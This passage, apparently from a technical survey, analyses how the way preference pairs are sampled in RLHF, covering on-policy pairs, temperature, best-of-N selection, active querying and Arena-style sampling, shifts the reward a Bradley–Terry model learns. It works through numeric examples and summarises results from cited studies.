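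### The argument for on-policy pairs

The argument for on-policy pairs, which compare two of the policy's own responses, is that reinforcement learning uses the reward model to score such responses, and a reward model is most accurate on the kind of comparison it was trained on.

The first premise is true when training starts and becomes less true as it goes on. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that regions the comparisons left unobserved become important once a policy is optimized against the fitted reward. But a shift in the policy matters even if no response is new. If a starting policy produces A and B 20% of the time each and C 60% of the time, a reward model fitted to on-policy pairs scores B 0.41 above A. With that policy as the reference and β at 0.1, the ideal policy produces B 98% of the time, A 2% of the time and C, which appeared in 86% of the comparisons, less than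 once in a million. The remaining choice is between A and B, and the reward model favors B although judges would prefer A 60% of the time.

Real policies can move far from the reference policy too. When Feng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ordinary on-policy pairs, its KL divergence from the reference policy reached 21.5 nats in one setting and 35.2 in another by the end of training. At 21.5 nats, a typical response from the trained model is about two billion times as likely under that model as under the reference policy. Part of this difference comes from small changes that add up over many tokens, so the figure overstates how different the responses look to a reader.

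*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates the policy that ideal training would produce. It measures a response's true reward by its percentile among the starting policy's responses. The ideal policy then gives percentile u a weight proportional to e^(u/β). At β = 0.1, the top tenth of the starting policy's responses receives 63% of the ideal policy's probability, at a KL divergence of only 1.3 nats. Yet only 1% of random pairs from the starting policy compare two responses from that top tenth. The paper shows that a reward model which ranks the top tenth correctly but misjudges the rest can still come close to the best achievable win rate at moderate KL. One that reverses the top responses may look acceptable at first but do badly as the policy moves further from the starting policy.

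The second premise needs restating. With three responses, frequent pairs do have the smaller errors. With language-model outputs, hardly any specific pair occurs twice, so no pair is frequent. What on-policy sampling gets right, by Proposition 2 of Munos and colleagues, is each response's average win rate against the current model. If the score gaps are small, σ is close to a straight line with slope 1/4, and that result becomes

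W(y) − 1/2 ≈ (r(y) − r̄)/4,

where r̄ is the policy's average score. The constants don't affect the direction of a policy-gradient step. So a small step that raises the fitted reward also raises the policy's win rate against its present self, whether or not any set of scores fits the votes. I find this the most convincing argument for on-policy pairs, because it doesn't assume Bradley–Terry. It covers only a small step, though. And a team that samples from ρ instead gets the same guarantee for the win rate against ρ, as far as the two models produce the same responses, so the real decision is which opponent the policy should learn to beat.

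Chen and colleagues study identity preference optimization (IPO), which directly maximizes the policy's average win rate against samples from μ, minus a KL penalty. With a uniform reference policy, IPO ranks responses by W, just as a Bradley–Terry fit does under independent sampling, so their results about ranking apply to both. They prove that whenever a majority winner exists, some μ puts it first, but no single μ does so for every pattern of preferences. One μ that works for a given pattern produces the majority winner nearly all the time. Every other response then wins less than half its comparisons, while the winner is mostly compared with itself and scores about one half. They also construct preferences with a clear majority order for which a suitable μ can put the best response in any position except last.

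On-policy sampling therefore preserves a majority winner that the model already produces most of the time, but it doesn't reliably make the model favor one otherwise, as the running example shows when C dominates the samples.

Sampling better responses can also widen the gaps IPO puts between them. Suppose Bradley–Terry holds, two good responses score 1 and 0, and all the others score −4. Against the poor responses, the good ones win 99.3% and 98.2% of the time, a difference of 1.1 percentage points. If μ instead produces only the two good responses, equally often, their win rates differ by 23 points, and IPO separates them about 20 times as strongly. A Bradley–Terry fit with unlimited votes would put the gap at 1 in both cases, if judges see all the pairs.

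### When judges see responses that the policy can't reach

Off-policy pairs can mislead training badly if most of the comparisons involve responses that the policy can hardly produce. Gölz and colleagues measure the harm to users. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses x over y with probability σ(γ(u(x) − u(y))). The steepness γ, which the paper calls β, measures how reliably users choose the response they like better. The training method must return a policy within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy. The method's distortion is the highest average utility that any such policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy it returns, in the worst case over populations and reference policies.

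They suggest that γ is about 4.6 if a user picks their least favorite response over their favorite 1% of the time. At that value, the construction in their Theorem 6 looks like this:

| Users | Share | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 9% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 91% | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |

Response a beats b in 67% of direct comparisons and has about twice the average utility (0.20 versus 0.09). Both usually lose to c, but b beats c 9.9% of the time, compared with 7.0% for a, because the minority's strong preference for b over c outweighs the majority's slight preference for a. So b gets the higher reward if c makes up more than about 85% of the responses that judges see.

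If the reference policy produces a and b equally often and c almost never, a KL limit of log 2 is enough to move all the probability onto either a or b, but too little to move much onto c. RLHF moves it onto b, and users get less than half the utility they could have had. The factor by which utility falls grows roughly like e^γ/γ and is about 220 at γ = 10.

The exponential growth is modest at realistic values. At γ = 4.6, the factor in this example is 2.2. It rises to about 6 with a minority of just over 3%, the smallest for which the argument works with these utilities. The proof also makes c extremely rare under the reference policy. To keep c's probability under the trained policy below 1%, its bound requires a reference probability below e^(−200).

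For a milder version, suppose that a and b are answers the policy can write, and c is an answer from a much stronger model. If nearly all comparisons include c, the reward ranks a and b by how often each is preferred to c, even though the policy can't write c.

Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be when the pairs come from the reference policy itself. Their construction fails in that case. If c is rare under the reference policy, judges mostly compare a with b, and a wins. If c is common, the policy can move to c, which most users like best. The distortion can still be at least about γ for large γ, but no useful upper limit appears to be known yet. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the analysis to overlapping groups of users, but for a method based on Nash learning, not RLHF.

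Munos and colleagues proposed an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most about 2.3 at γ = 4.6 and about 5 at γ = 10, for any comparison distribution that covers every pair. Brodkey and colleagues obtain the same limit for each group whether judges see uniformly random pairs or one response from the current policy and one drawn uniformly from the rest of a fixed list. If the list has m responses, their error bound requires about m/2 times fewer comparisons for the second design. The choice of pairs therefore affects how fast their method learns, but not the utility it guarantees in the limit.

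Matching the reference policy isn't enough to bound distortion if a team draws the two responses jointly. In Theorem 9 of Gölz and colleagues, which uses the chain of neighboring responses described earlier, the reference policy is uniform and judges see nearly all responses equally often. Distortion is still unbounded for any γ because judges mostly compare neighbors. A large loss requires a long chain, though. At γ = 5, average utility halves by the eleventh response, but a tenfold loss takes more than 200 responses.

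### PILAF

Feng and colleagues designed PILAF for a different problem, which exists even if Bradley–Terry is true. DPO's gradient on a pair is proportional to p − q, the true win rate minus the predicted one. Write Δr* for the true reward gap and Δr for the gap in the model's implicit reward. To first order,

p − q ≈ σ′(Δr)(Δr* − Δr), with σ′(t) = σ(t)(1 − σ(t)).

A step that directly improved the RLHF objective would use Δr* − Δr on pairs from the current policy, without the factor σ′. That factor is 0.25 when the model assigns both responses the same reward and 0.10 when the rewards differ by 2, so ordinary on-policy training gives too little weight to pairs with large predicted reward gaps.

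PILAF makes up for this by sampling lopsided pairs more often. It defines two variants of the current policy, one proportional to π(y)e^(r(y)) and the other to π(y)e^(−r(y)). Some pairs consist of two ordinary samples from π and the rest of one sample from each variant. In the right proportions, the frequency of a pair becomes proportional to

π(y)π(z)[1 + cosh(Δr)] = π(y)π(z)/(2σ′(Δr)),

and the unwanted factor cancels. The practical version uses each kind of pair half the time and works token by token. If h and h_ref are the logits of the current and reference models (their raw scores for the next token), the variants use (1 + β)h − βh_ref and (1 − β)h + βh_ref. One variant exaggerates what training has changed, and the other moves partway back to the reference policy.

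The derivation assumes Bradley–Terry throughout, and an accompanying result on statistical precision also assumes that the model can express the true reward. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), which replaces the KL penalty with a wider class of penalties, assumes Bradley–Terry as well.

If the assumption fails, PILAF's extra weight on lopsided pairs changes the projection target. In the running example, suppose the current model produces A and B equally often. With ordinary on-policy pairs, A and B tie when C makes up a third of the samples. If the model's implicit reward has settled under PILAF's weighting, they tie when C makes up about 24%. A sampling scheme meant only to speed up learning can therefore change which response ranks first.

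Feng and colleagues tested PILAF on Llama-3.1-8B with prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, using a strong existing reward model in place of human judges. In the iterative setting, they labeled responses to all the prompts before training on them, while in the online setting they labeled new pairs at every training step. The rewards in the table come from the same reward model that replaced the human judges, and they can be compared only within a column.

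| Source of the pairs | Iterative: reward | Iterative: KL | Online: reward | Online: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current model | −10.16 | 35.2 | −4.96 | 21.5 |
| One current, one reference | −10.51 | 22.9 | −6.42 | 16.5 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −4.88 | 15.4 |

PILAF earned the highest reward in both settings, with much less drift than ordinary on-policy sampling. In the iterative setting, it reached the other methods' final rewards about 40% sooner. Generating its pairs takes about 1.5 times as much computation, but the labeling cost per pair is the same. Pairing the current model with the reference gave lower rewards in both settings, but that method also used a modified loss, so its lower rewards can't be attributed to the pairs alone.

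The simulated judge chose between responses according to Bradley–Terry, using its own scores, so one set of scores fitted all the votes. With a flexible enough model and enough data, every source of pairs would have led to the same reward. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of pairs affects how efficiently a model learns, but it can't show what PILAF does when no single set of scores fits the judges' votes.

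### An experiment with a fixed judge

Zhang and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy pairs more directly, in an appendix. They used medical prompts and trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a small model with little tuning. This model wrote the responses in the on-policy pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, wrote those in the off-policy pairs. GPT-4.1 chose the winner of each pair. The team fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to each dataset and to the two combined, then trained the policy with each reward model. GPT-4.1 compared the trained policies' answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the fully tuned version of the same model. The team also scored the policies on HealthBench, which grades medical answers against expert-written criteria.

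| Pairs used for the reward model | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Off-policy | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Both | 30.7% | 0.303 |

The policy's win rate before training was 10.8%, so all three reward models helped. On-policy pairs did better than off-policy pairs on both measures. Adding off-policy pairs to on-policy ones raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned superficial features from the extra pairs that the judge prefers.

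Using one judge throughout rules out a change in preferences between training and evaluation, but it doesn't separate misspecification from the other effects of changing the pairs. The reward model trained on Gemini's responses had no training data resembling the responses it would have to score, which is a gap in coverage. Two answers from a strong model may also be harder to tell apart, which makes the labels noisier. The combined dataset was twice as large as the others. Each of its pairs also seems to have come from a single source, in which case the judge never compared a Gemini answer with a Qwen answer to the same prompt, and the reward model had to infer which was better from other prompts.

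The differences are not large compared with sampling error either. With 1,000 evaluation prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, not counting variation between training runs.

Zhang and colleagues add that other teams have trained good Bradley–Terry models on off-policy data, with up to 20 million samples. If more data closes the gap between on-policy and off-policy training, the main cause was probably coverage or noise, because the effect of misspecification remains even with unlimited votes. To isolate that effect, a team would have to fix a set of responses, collect many votes on every pair, and fit reward models to the same votes with the pairs weighted differently.

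### Temperature

Temperature changes the comparison distribution without changing the model. Sampling a whole response at temperature T means raising each response's probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to one. Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the most likely responses, and raising it evens out the probabilities. Suppose a model produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 at temperature 1, and a team draws both responses of each pair independently.

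| Temperature | Probabilities of A, B, C | Comparisons that include B | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 10%, 40% | 31% | −0.09 |
| 0.5 | 60%, 2%, 38% | 9% | −0.06 |
| 0.25 | 71%, 0.1%, 29% | 0.6% | +0.05 |

B ranks first at temperature 1 and A ranks first at 0.25, because C's share drops below one third once the temperature falls below about 0.325. A lower temperature doesn't always favor A. If C were the model's most likely response, its share would stay above one third at every temperature, and B would always rank first.

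The last row also illustrates poor coverage. Of 10,000 comparisons at temperature 0.25, only about 55 would include B, so the standard error of A's lead would be about 0.28, more than five times the lead. The low temperature both reverses the projection target and makes the reversal almost impossible to detect.

Language models apply temperature to each token, not to whole responses, which can give quite different results. Suppose the first token separates A from the other two responses, with probability 0.5 each way, and the second separates B from C, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. At temperature 1, this gives the same 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 as before. At 0.25, the first split is still even, but C's probability in the second rises to 99.6%. C's overall share therefore rises to almost 50%, and B still ranks first. If the first token separates C from the other two instead, C's share at 0.25 falls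 to 17% and A ranks first. So the effect of a temperature setting depends on where in the text the responses diverge, even when the whole-response probabilities at temperature 1 are the same.

Lower temperatures also make the two responses in a pair more alike. In the example, the two draws are identical 42% of the time at temperature 1 and 59% of the time at 0.25. Near-copies can get more lopsided votes than their quality would suggest, as the Arena data showed for related models. But if the responses differ little in quality, labels become less reliable. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) calculate the size of this effect, assuming that the quality of a model's responses to a prompt is normally distributed and that votes follow Bradley–Terry. The better response wins 67.5% of the votes when the standard deviation of quality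 is 1 on the score scale, and 77.8% when it is 2.

Whether a team should look for pairs with large differences depends on what it wants to learn. Feng and colleagues show that, for the same difference in the reward's gradients, a vote is most informative about the parameters when the two responses are close in quality. Evenly matched pairs are therefore best for measuring the size of a score gap, because a vote whose outcome is nearly certain provides little information. To find out which response is better, a team needs a gap large enough to stand out from the noise. Under Bradley–Terry, the ratio of the gap to its standard error is highest at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time.

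Temperature changes the response frequencies, the similarity of the pairs and the coverage all at once, so a difference in reward-model accuracy between two temperatures wouldn't show which change was responsible. Temperature also complicates the term "on-policy". If a team samples its comparison pairs at temperature 0.7 and then runs reinforcement learning at temperature 1, both sets of responses come from the model in training, but the scores rank responses by their win rate against the samples drawn at 0.7 rather than those the policy produces at 1.

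## Choosing pairs by score: best-of-N selection and active querying

The choice of models and temperature determines which responses judges are likely to see. Many teams also choose pairs by how good the responses seem. Some ask the judge for the best of several responses, then record only some of the comparisons that the answer implies. Others use the current reward model to pick the next pair to label. Selection that uses the verdict can change a pair's recorded win rate, while selection before the verdict changes only how often each pair appears, provided that the same judges vote on every pair.

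### Recording part of a ranking

Suppose each of the ten annotators in the running example ranks A, B and C together. A team could record every pair from each ranking, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Under the first kind of selection, it could instead record only the annotator's favorite against one of the other two at random, or only the favorite against the last choice.

| Pairs recorded from each ranking | A over B | B over C | A over C | A's score minus B's |
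|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 60% | 90% | 70% | 0 |
| Best against a random other | 60% | 100% | 100% | +0.41 |
| Best against worst | 25% | 100% | 100% | −1.10 |

C never wins in the last two rows, because no annotator ranks it first. Its fitted score falls without limit, while A's lead over B approaches the value in the table. In the last row, A's recorded win rate against B is 25%, although 60% of the annotators prefer A. Only four annotators put A and B at opposite ends of their rankings, and three of those four prefer B. The five who rank A > B > C also prefer A to B, but the team records only their preference for A over C.

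If the reference policy produces A and B equally often and β is 0.1, the ideal policy produces A about 58 times as often as B in the second row, and B about 59,000 times as often as A in the third. Reweighting the recorded pairs can't undo this, because the 25% is already in the data.

### The reward that best-of-N pairs encode

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a reward model learns from best-of-N data. They assume that every response has a true reward and that, from N candidates drawn from a base distribution, the judge always picks the one with the highest true reward as the preferred response.

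Their simplest case draws the rejected response separately from the same base distribution. The preferred and rejected responses are then independent, so a Bradley–Terry model fits the data exactly. By a result in an earlier paper from Pukdee and colleagues, the fitted score is the log of how often a response appears as the winner relative to how often it appears as the loser. Here that gives

r(y) = log( P_best(y)/P_base(y) ) + constant,

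where P_best(y) is the probability that y is the best of N draws.

To find P_best, let F(y) be the probability that a random draw is no better than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it is strictly worse. If no two responses tie, the best of N draws is y when all N are no better than y but not all are strictly worse, which has probability F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N. When each response has a tiny probability, as with long texts, this is close to N · F(y)^(N−1) · P_base(y). The base probability then cancels in the reward, which becomes (N − 1) log F(y) plus a constant, where F(y) is the response's quality percentile.

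In a second case, the rejected response is the lowest-scoring one in a separate batch of N. The reward is then N − 1 times the logit of the percentile F, or (N − 1) log(F/(1 − F)).

| Rejected response | 50th to 90th percentile, N = 2 | 50th to 90th, N = 8 | 90th to 99th, N = 2 | 90th to 99th, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate random draw | 0.59 | 4.1 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Worst of a separate batch | 2.2 | 15.4 | 2.4 | 16.8 |

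The size of the true reward gap doesn't affect these numbers. A response at the 90th percentile gets the same score whether it is slightly or vastly better than the median one. The judge would choose it over the median response every time, but with N = 2 and a rejected response drawn separately at random, the score gap between them is 0.59, which corresponds to a recorded win rate of only 64%. The judge never compares the two responses in a recorded pair, and the "rejected" response is the better one a third of the time with N = 2 and a ninth of the time with N = 8.

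Pukdee and colleagues prove that both rewards rank responses in the true order, for any N and any base distribution that can produce them. The order is enough for a leaderboard, but a policy also depends on the gaps between rewards. If the base distribution is the reference policy and the rejected response is a separate random draw, the ideal policy gives a response at percentile F a weight proportional to F^((N−1)/β). Raising N from 2 to 8 with β fixed therefore has the same effect on this policy as dividing β by seven. With β = 1, the policy is the distribution of the best of N samples. With β = 0.1, it is the distribution of the best of 11 samples when N = 2, and the best of 71 when N = 8. The top tenth of the reference policy's responses then receives 69% of the probability when N = 2 and 99.9% when N = 8.

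### When both responses come from the same candidates

Teams usually take the rejected response from the same N candidates, either at random or by picking the worst. If the judge is perfectly consistent, the better response wins every recorded comparison. Widening any score gap in the better response's favor then always lowers the loss, so no finite set of scores minimizes it, however much data the team collects.

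Limiting the scores restores a solution, which then depends on the comparison distribution. Suppose a base distribution produces three responses equally often, the team pairs the best of N with a random other candidate, and scores must stay between −2 and 2. The best response scores 2 and the worst −2. With N = 2, the middle response scores 0. With N = 8, the judge's preferences are the same, but the middle response scores about −1.6, close to the worst, because it is paired with the best response 16 times as often as with the worst.

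Pukdee and colleagues show that, for a suitable class of bounded reward models, the difference between these practical variants and their independent counterparts shrinks as N grows. Their bound on the difference falls in proportion to 1/(N − 1) when the rejected response is random and exponentially when it is the worst. N = 8 isn't always large enough to make the difference negligible. In the three-response example with the same limit on scores, drawing the rejected response separately would give the middle response a score of about −1.0 instead of −1.6. The paper leaves the behavior at small N as an open question.

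Real judges are noisy, so the better response sometimes loses, and the scores may stay finite even if no limit is imposed on them. But when judges disagree with each other, the selection can again reverse the order, as the ranking example shows.

### How large N should be

A larger N widens the score gaps, which makes the order of two responses easier to learn from limited data. It also makes some kinds of pairs rare. When the rejected response is drawn separately, both responses come from the lower half of the base distribution in one in eight comparisons if N = 2, but in only one in 512 if N = 8. As N grows further, nearly every comparison includes the best response. If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate batch, nearly every comparison is between the best response and the worst.

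Pukdee and colleagues measure this loss using the connectivity measure from their earlier paper. They show that connectivity can fall exponentially with N, while the gaps grow only linearly. They conclude that a large N is better when labels are scarce, and a small N when a team can label many pairs cheaply.

Their synthetic experiment is consistent with this. They trained reward models on best-of-N pairs with separately drawn rejected responses. Larger N gave better accuracy when there were few pairs, but N = 2 did at least as well with 8,192 or more pairs, and it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points with 131,072 pairs.

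On language-model responses, the advantage of large N shrank with more data but did not reverse. The team generated responses to UltraFeedback prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, used an existing reward model as the judge, and trained a linear scoring layer on a frozen Llama model. When the rejected response was chosen at random from the candidates, 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2. The N = 2 dataset required half as many generated responses but four times as many pairs. Pairing the best candidate with the worst helped more than pairing it with a random one when data were scarce, and about as much when data were plentiful.

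The score gap between two responses also grows with the share of responses in the base distribution whose quality falls between theirs. The team therefore recommends generating more responses that fall between the ones a reward model most needs to tell apart. For safety, these would be mediocre answers that fall between harmful and acceptable ones.

They tested this on three datasets with N = 4 by making responses in chosen quality bands more or less common. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, adding responses from the low end raised accuracy most, and adding them near the top lowered it substantially. On GSM8K, a dataset of math problems, removing responses from the middle of the range raised accuracy. The GSM8K result seems to conflict with the advice, plausibly because the generated answers were already concentrated at about the same reward as the correct test answers, so the middle of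 the generated range was not the middle of the range that mattered. This explanation relies on seeing where the test responses fell, which a developer would need to know in advance.

These experiments measured only how often a reward model ordered two responses correctly, not how the larger gaps affect a policy trained on the scores. The judge also followed a single reward throughout, so the experiments couldn't reveal reversals like the one in the ranking example.

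### Rules for choosing the next pair

Active querying is meant to reduce the number of labels needed by choosing informative pairs to compare. The simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, selects the pair whose predicted win rate is closest to one half.

Information-based rules come from the statistical theory of experimental design. A D-optimal design minimizes the volume of the joint confidence region for the model's parameters, and a G-optimal design minimizes the model's largest prediction variance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that such methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model. Researchers have not fully studied how good those approximations are for deep networks.

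Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that these designs use only the width of confidence intervals. If the interval for a score gap lies entirely above zero, the better response is already clear, however wide the interval is. The next label should instead go to a pair whose interval includes zero, even if that interval is narrow, because the order is still in doubt. Their design therefore divides the uncertainty about each gap by the size of the gap, which shifts labels toward near-ties.

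Dueling-bandit rules were designed to find the best option through repeated pairwise comparisons. Double Thompson sampling, for example, draws two random sets of scores from the model's current distribution over scores and selects the top response under each, so it tends to compare two strong responses. Other recent rules instead favor pairs whose responses differ greatly in quality. PILAF, for example, oversamples such pairs.

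### Why the rule can change the answer

If Bradley–Terry holds, choosing pairs adaptively does no harm to the likelihood. Let s_t be the probability that the rule selects pair t, given all earlier votes. The probability of the whole dataset is

Π s_t(pair t | earlier votes) · P(vote t | pair t, r).

Given the earlier votes, s_t doesn't depend on the unknown true scores. It therefore drops out when a team maximizes the likelihood over r, leaving the same likelihood as if the team had fixed the pairs in advance. With enough votes linking all the responses, the fit still converges to the true scores.

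The same cancellation occurs when the Bradley–Terry model is misspecified, but the fit then converges to the projection target for the comparison distribution that the selection rule produces. That distribution depends on the fitted scores, which depend on the earlier pairs and their votes, so the team sets the weights on pairs only indirectly, by choosing the rule.

Statisticians identified this problem well before RLHF. Sugiyama (2005), in *Active Learning for Misspecified Models*, noted that active-learning methods often assume a correct model and proposed one for regression that tolerates more misspecification. Bach (2006), in *Active Learning for Misspecified Generalized Linear Models*, analyzed a family of models that includes logistic regression and therefore Bradley–Terry. Choosing training inputs from a different distribution than the test inputs can leave a bias that does not vanish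 with more data, unless the model is correct or the fit weights each observation to compensate.

Bach also ran simulations on synthetic classification problems with up to 100 labeled points. Three standard selection rules, including uncertainty sampling, did worse than random selection and converged to the wrong estimate. His own method, which adjusts the weights as well as the selection, did better than random. His proof for adaptively chosen inputs covers only correctly specified models, so the simulations are more direct evidence of how adaptive rules behave when the model is misspecified.

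In the running example, suppose a team starts with 1,000 votes on each pair. The model rates A and B equal and gives each an 80% chance of beating C. Uncertainty sampling now selects A and B, whose true win rate is 60%, so A moves ahead. After 3,000 more votes on that pair, A leads by 0.28, and after 7,000 it leads by 0.34. The predicted win rate for A against B is still the closest to one half, so the rule never selects another pair. Different rules lead to different results from the same start:

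| Rule after the first 3,000 votes | Where the comparisons end up | A's score minus B's |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally | One third each | 0 |
| Win rate closest to one half | Nearly all A–B | +0.41 |
| D-optimal design at the fitted scores | 41% A–B, 31% B–C, 28% A–C | +0.09 |
| Largest predicted gap | Nearly all B–C | −0.29 |

These are limits with unlimited votes, apart from the first 3,000, which I treat as matching the true win rates exactly.

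The shift caused by uncertainty sampling seems helpful here, since six in ten annotators prefer A to B. More generally, sampling more near-ties improves the fit on pairs whose order is in doubt, and an error on a lopsided pair is less likely to reverse its order. A team that wants to classify each pair correctly has some reason to accept the bias.

The benefit depends on the starting votes, though. Suppose the team starts with only 100 votes on A–B and 5,000 on each of the other pairs. The model then gives A a 23% chance of beating B and a 71% chance of beating C. Uncertainty sampling selects A–C because 71% is closer to one half. The new votes mostly match the model's predictions, and even an unlimited number of them would leave B ahead of A by 1.27. Uncertainty sampling never returns to A–B, the one pair whose votes would reveal the error. A D-optimal design would avoid this because it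 aims to put about half of all comparisons on A–B.

When majority preferences among three responses form a cycle, selecting near-tied pairs can't produce a stable order. If extra votes put X ahead of Y, the other two pairs are closer to tied, so uncertainty sampling selects them next and the scores drift back toward a three-way tie.

Some systems choose annotators as well as response pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that send each comparison to the annotator whose expertise should be most useful, and one that uses a D-optimal criterion to select conversations and annotators jointly. If annotators disagree, choosing annotators changes the win rates, even though the selection happens before the verdict.

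### Results against random pairs

Evidence that active querying saves labels is mixed, and the most useful rules often select pairs whose responses differ clearly in quality instead of close calls. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of choosing pairs. They generated responses to UltraFeedback prompts with 30 open-weight language models and used another language model as the judge. An ensemble of small networks estimated rewards and the uncertainty of those estimates. They then trained a standard Bradley–Terry reward model on each resulting dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2. They also trained a language model on each dataset with DPO and tested it on four other benchmarks.

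| How the rule selects a pair | Gain for the reward model | Average gain with DPO |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Best of 4 against a random other | 0.287 | 0.036 |
| Best against worst of all 30 | 0.318 | 0.111 |
| Most uncertain outcome | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| Likely winner against its strongest rival | 0.230 | 0.016 |
| Likely best against likely worst | 0.312 | 0.127 |
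| Largest plausible gap | 0.339 | 0.120 |
| Qwen 3 32B against Qwen 3 0.6B | 0.100 | 0.137 |

The gains are relative to the starting model. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.02 for reward models and 0.008 for DPO as significant. By that standard, selecting the most uncertain outcome did not improve the reward model over random pairs, and the two rules that favor strong responses made it worse. Their two new rules did better than random on both measures. One pairs a likely best response with a likely worst one, and the other chooses the pair with the largest plausible gap. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from these rules outperformed 60,000 random pairs.

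The rule in the last row uses no judge and always labels the larger model's response as the winner. Since the two models generate responses independently, the log-ratio result applies, and the reward that best fits these labels measures how much more likely a response is under the 32-billion-parameter model than under the 0.6-billion-parameter one. That may be a useful direction for DPO, but it is a poor substitute for judgments of quality. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the reward model's weakness to the narrow range of responses from two models in the same family.

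The confidence bounds in this study assume Bradley–Terry. The judge rated each response separately, and the response with the higher average rating won, so the verdicts on each prompt followed a single ranking, with no cycles and none of the disagreement behind the running example. The results are good evidence about label efficiency, but they don't show whether a selection rule shifts the target when no single score fits the judges' preferences.

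*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also compared active selection with random pairs, using language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters trained by online DPO, whose loss assumes Bradley–Terry. The active method selected the prompts on which the model's responses were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. It gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs from the same model, although each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

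One possible reason for the difference is the pool of responses. Responses from thirty models of different sizes vary widely in quality, while samples from one current policy may contain few large quality gaps that a random draw would miss. Oh and colleagues also tested only one active method.

Active selection did help in one fragile setting, training Gemma-2B for harmlessness. With random pairs, average scores on general benchmarks fell by 10 and 12 percentage points under two of the judges, because some runs collapsed. Active selection kept the average change below half a point. Win rates alone could be misleading, since some models won more than 90% of comparisons under a weak judge while losing over 10 points on the benchmarks.

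Zhao and Jun report that their near-tie methods needed fewer labels than existing methods on real and synthetic preference data. Their guarantee assumes that a Bradley–Terry-type model is correct and that its reward is a linear function of known features, so it doesn't cover a case like A, B and C.

### Adaptive pairs on Chatbot Arena

Arena's designers considered misspecification from the start. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, define a model's score as the best Bradley–Terry fit under a uniform distribution over pairs of models, whether or not Bradley–Terry holds. Their selection rule gives pair a a probability proportional to

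√(Σ_a/n_a) − √(Σ_a/(n_a + 1)),

where n_a is the number of votes on the pair so far and Σ_a is the estimated variance for its win rate. This is the expected reduction in the width of the confidence interval from one more vote. For large n_a, it is roughly proportional to √Σ_a divided by n_a^1.5. With equal variances, a pair that already has four times as many votes as another is only an eighth as likely to come up next. The rule therefore keeps returning to neglected pairs, unlike pure uncertainty sampling.

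To test it, Chiang and colleagues fitted scores to 213,576 real votes and simulated new votes from those scores. Random selection needed 6,800 votes to estimate the win rates as precisely as adaptive selection did with 4,400. The advantage was much smaller for the scores themselves, where random selection needed 17,200 votes and adaptive selection needed 16,400. The simulated votes followed Bradley–Terry exactly, so the test measured only precision.

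Arena's fit also weights each vote in inverse proportion to its pair's selection probability, so that the scores estimate the fit to uniformly sampled pairs. Under the simpler policy Arena now uses, described in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, public models typically have equal chances of selection, with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. According to the policy, reweighting keeps the scores unbiased however Arena sets the probabilities. This claim applies only to the fit to uniformly sampled pairs from the current pool of models, and adding several versions of one model still changes that pool.

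In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) look for more informative matchups by estimating how much each possible vote would change the fitted scores. Choosing matchups this way reduced the uncertainty about a target model with fewer votes than Arena-style selection, although their measure of uncertainty assumes Bradley–Terry. They also found that adding nine votes to a dataset of 57,477 could change the top model, even when the model with the higher fitted score won every added vote. This is stronger evidence of a near-tie at the top than of a problem with honest active querying, because in real votes between close rivals the favorite would often lose and most of the effect would cancel out.

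*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) avoids the dependence by defining the ranking score directly from the pairwise win rates. The score can be, for example, a model's average win rate against all the others, or a least-squares fit to the log-odds with equal weight on every pair. The paper then derives the labeling policy that gives the narrowest confidence intervals for a fixed budget. As long as every pair has some chance of being selected, that policy affects the precision of the estimate but not the definition of the score.

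## What happens over repeated rounds of RLHF

In repeated rounds of RLHF, as in active querying, the current reward model affects which pairs judges compare next, because it is used to train the policy that writes the next round's responses. If Bradley–Terry holds, unlimited votes give the same reward in every round and only the policy changes. Otherwise, the Bradley–Terry reward that best fits the votes changes with each new policy. The order of two responses can then reverse between rounds, or keep changing indefinitely, even if the judges' preferences stay the same.

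### One round as a map

Let π_t be the policy that writes the responses for a round, w_t the resulting comparison distribution and r_t the projection target. One round is the sequence

π_t → w_t → r_t → π_{t+1}.

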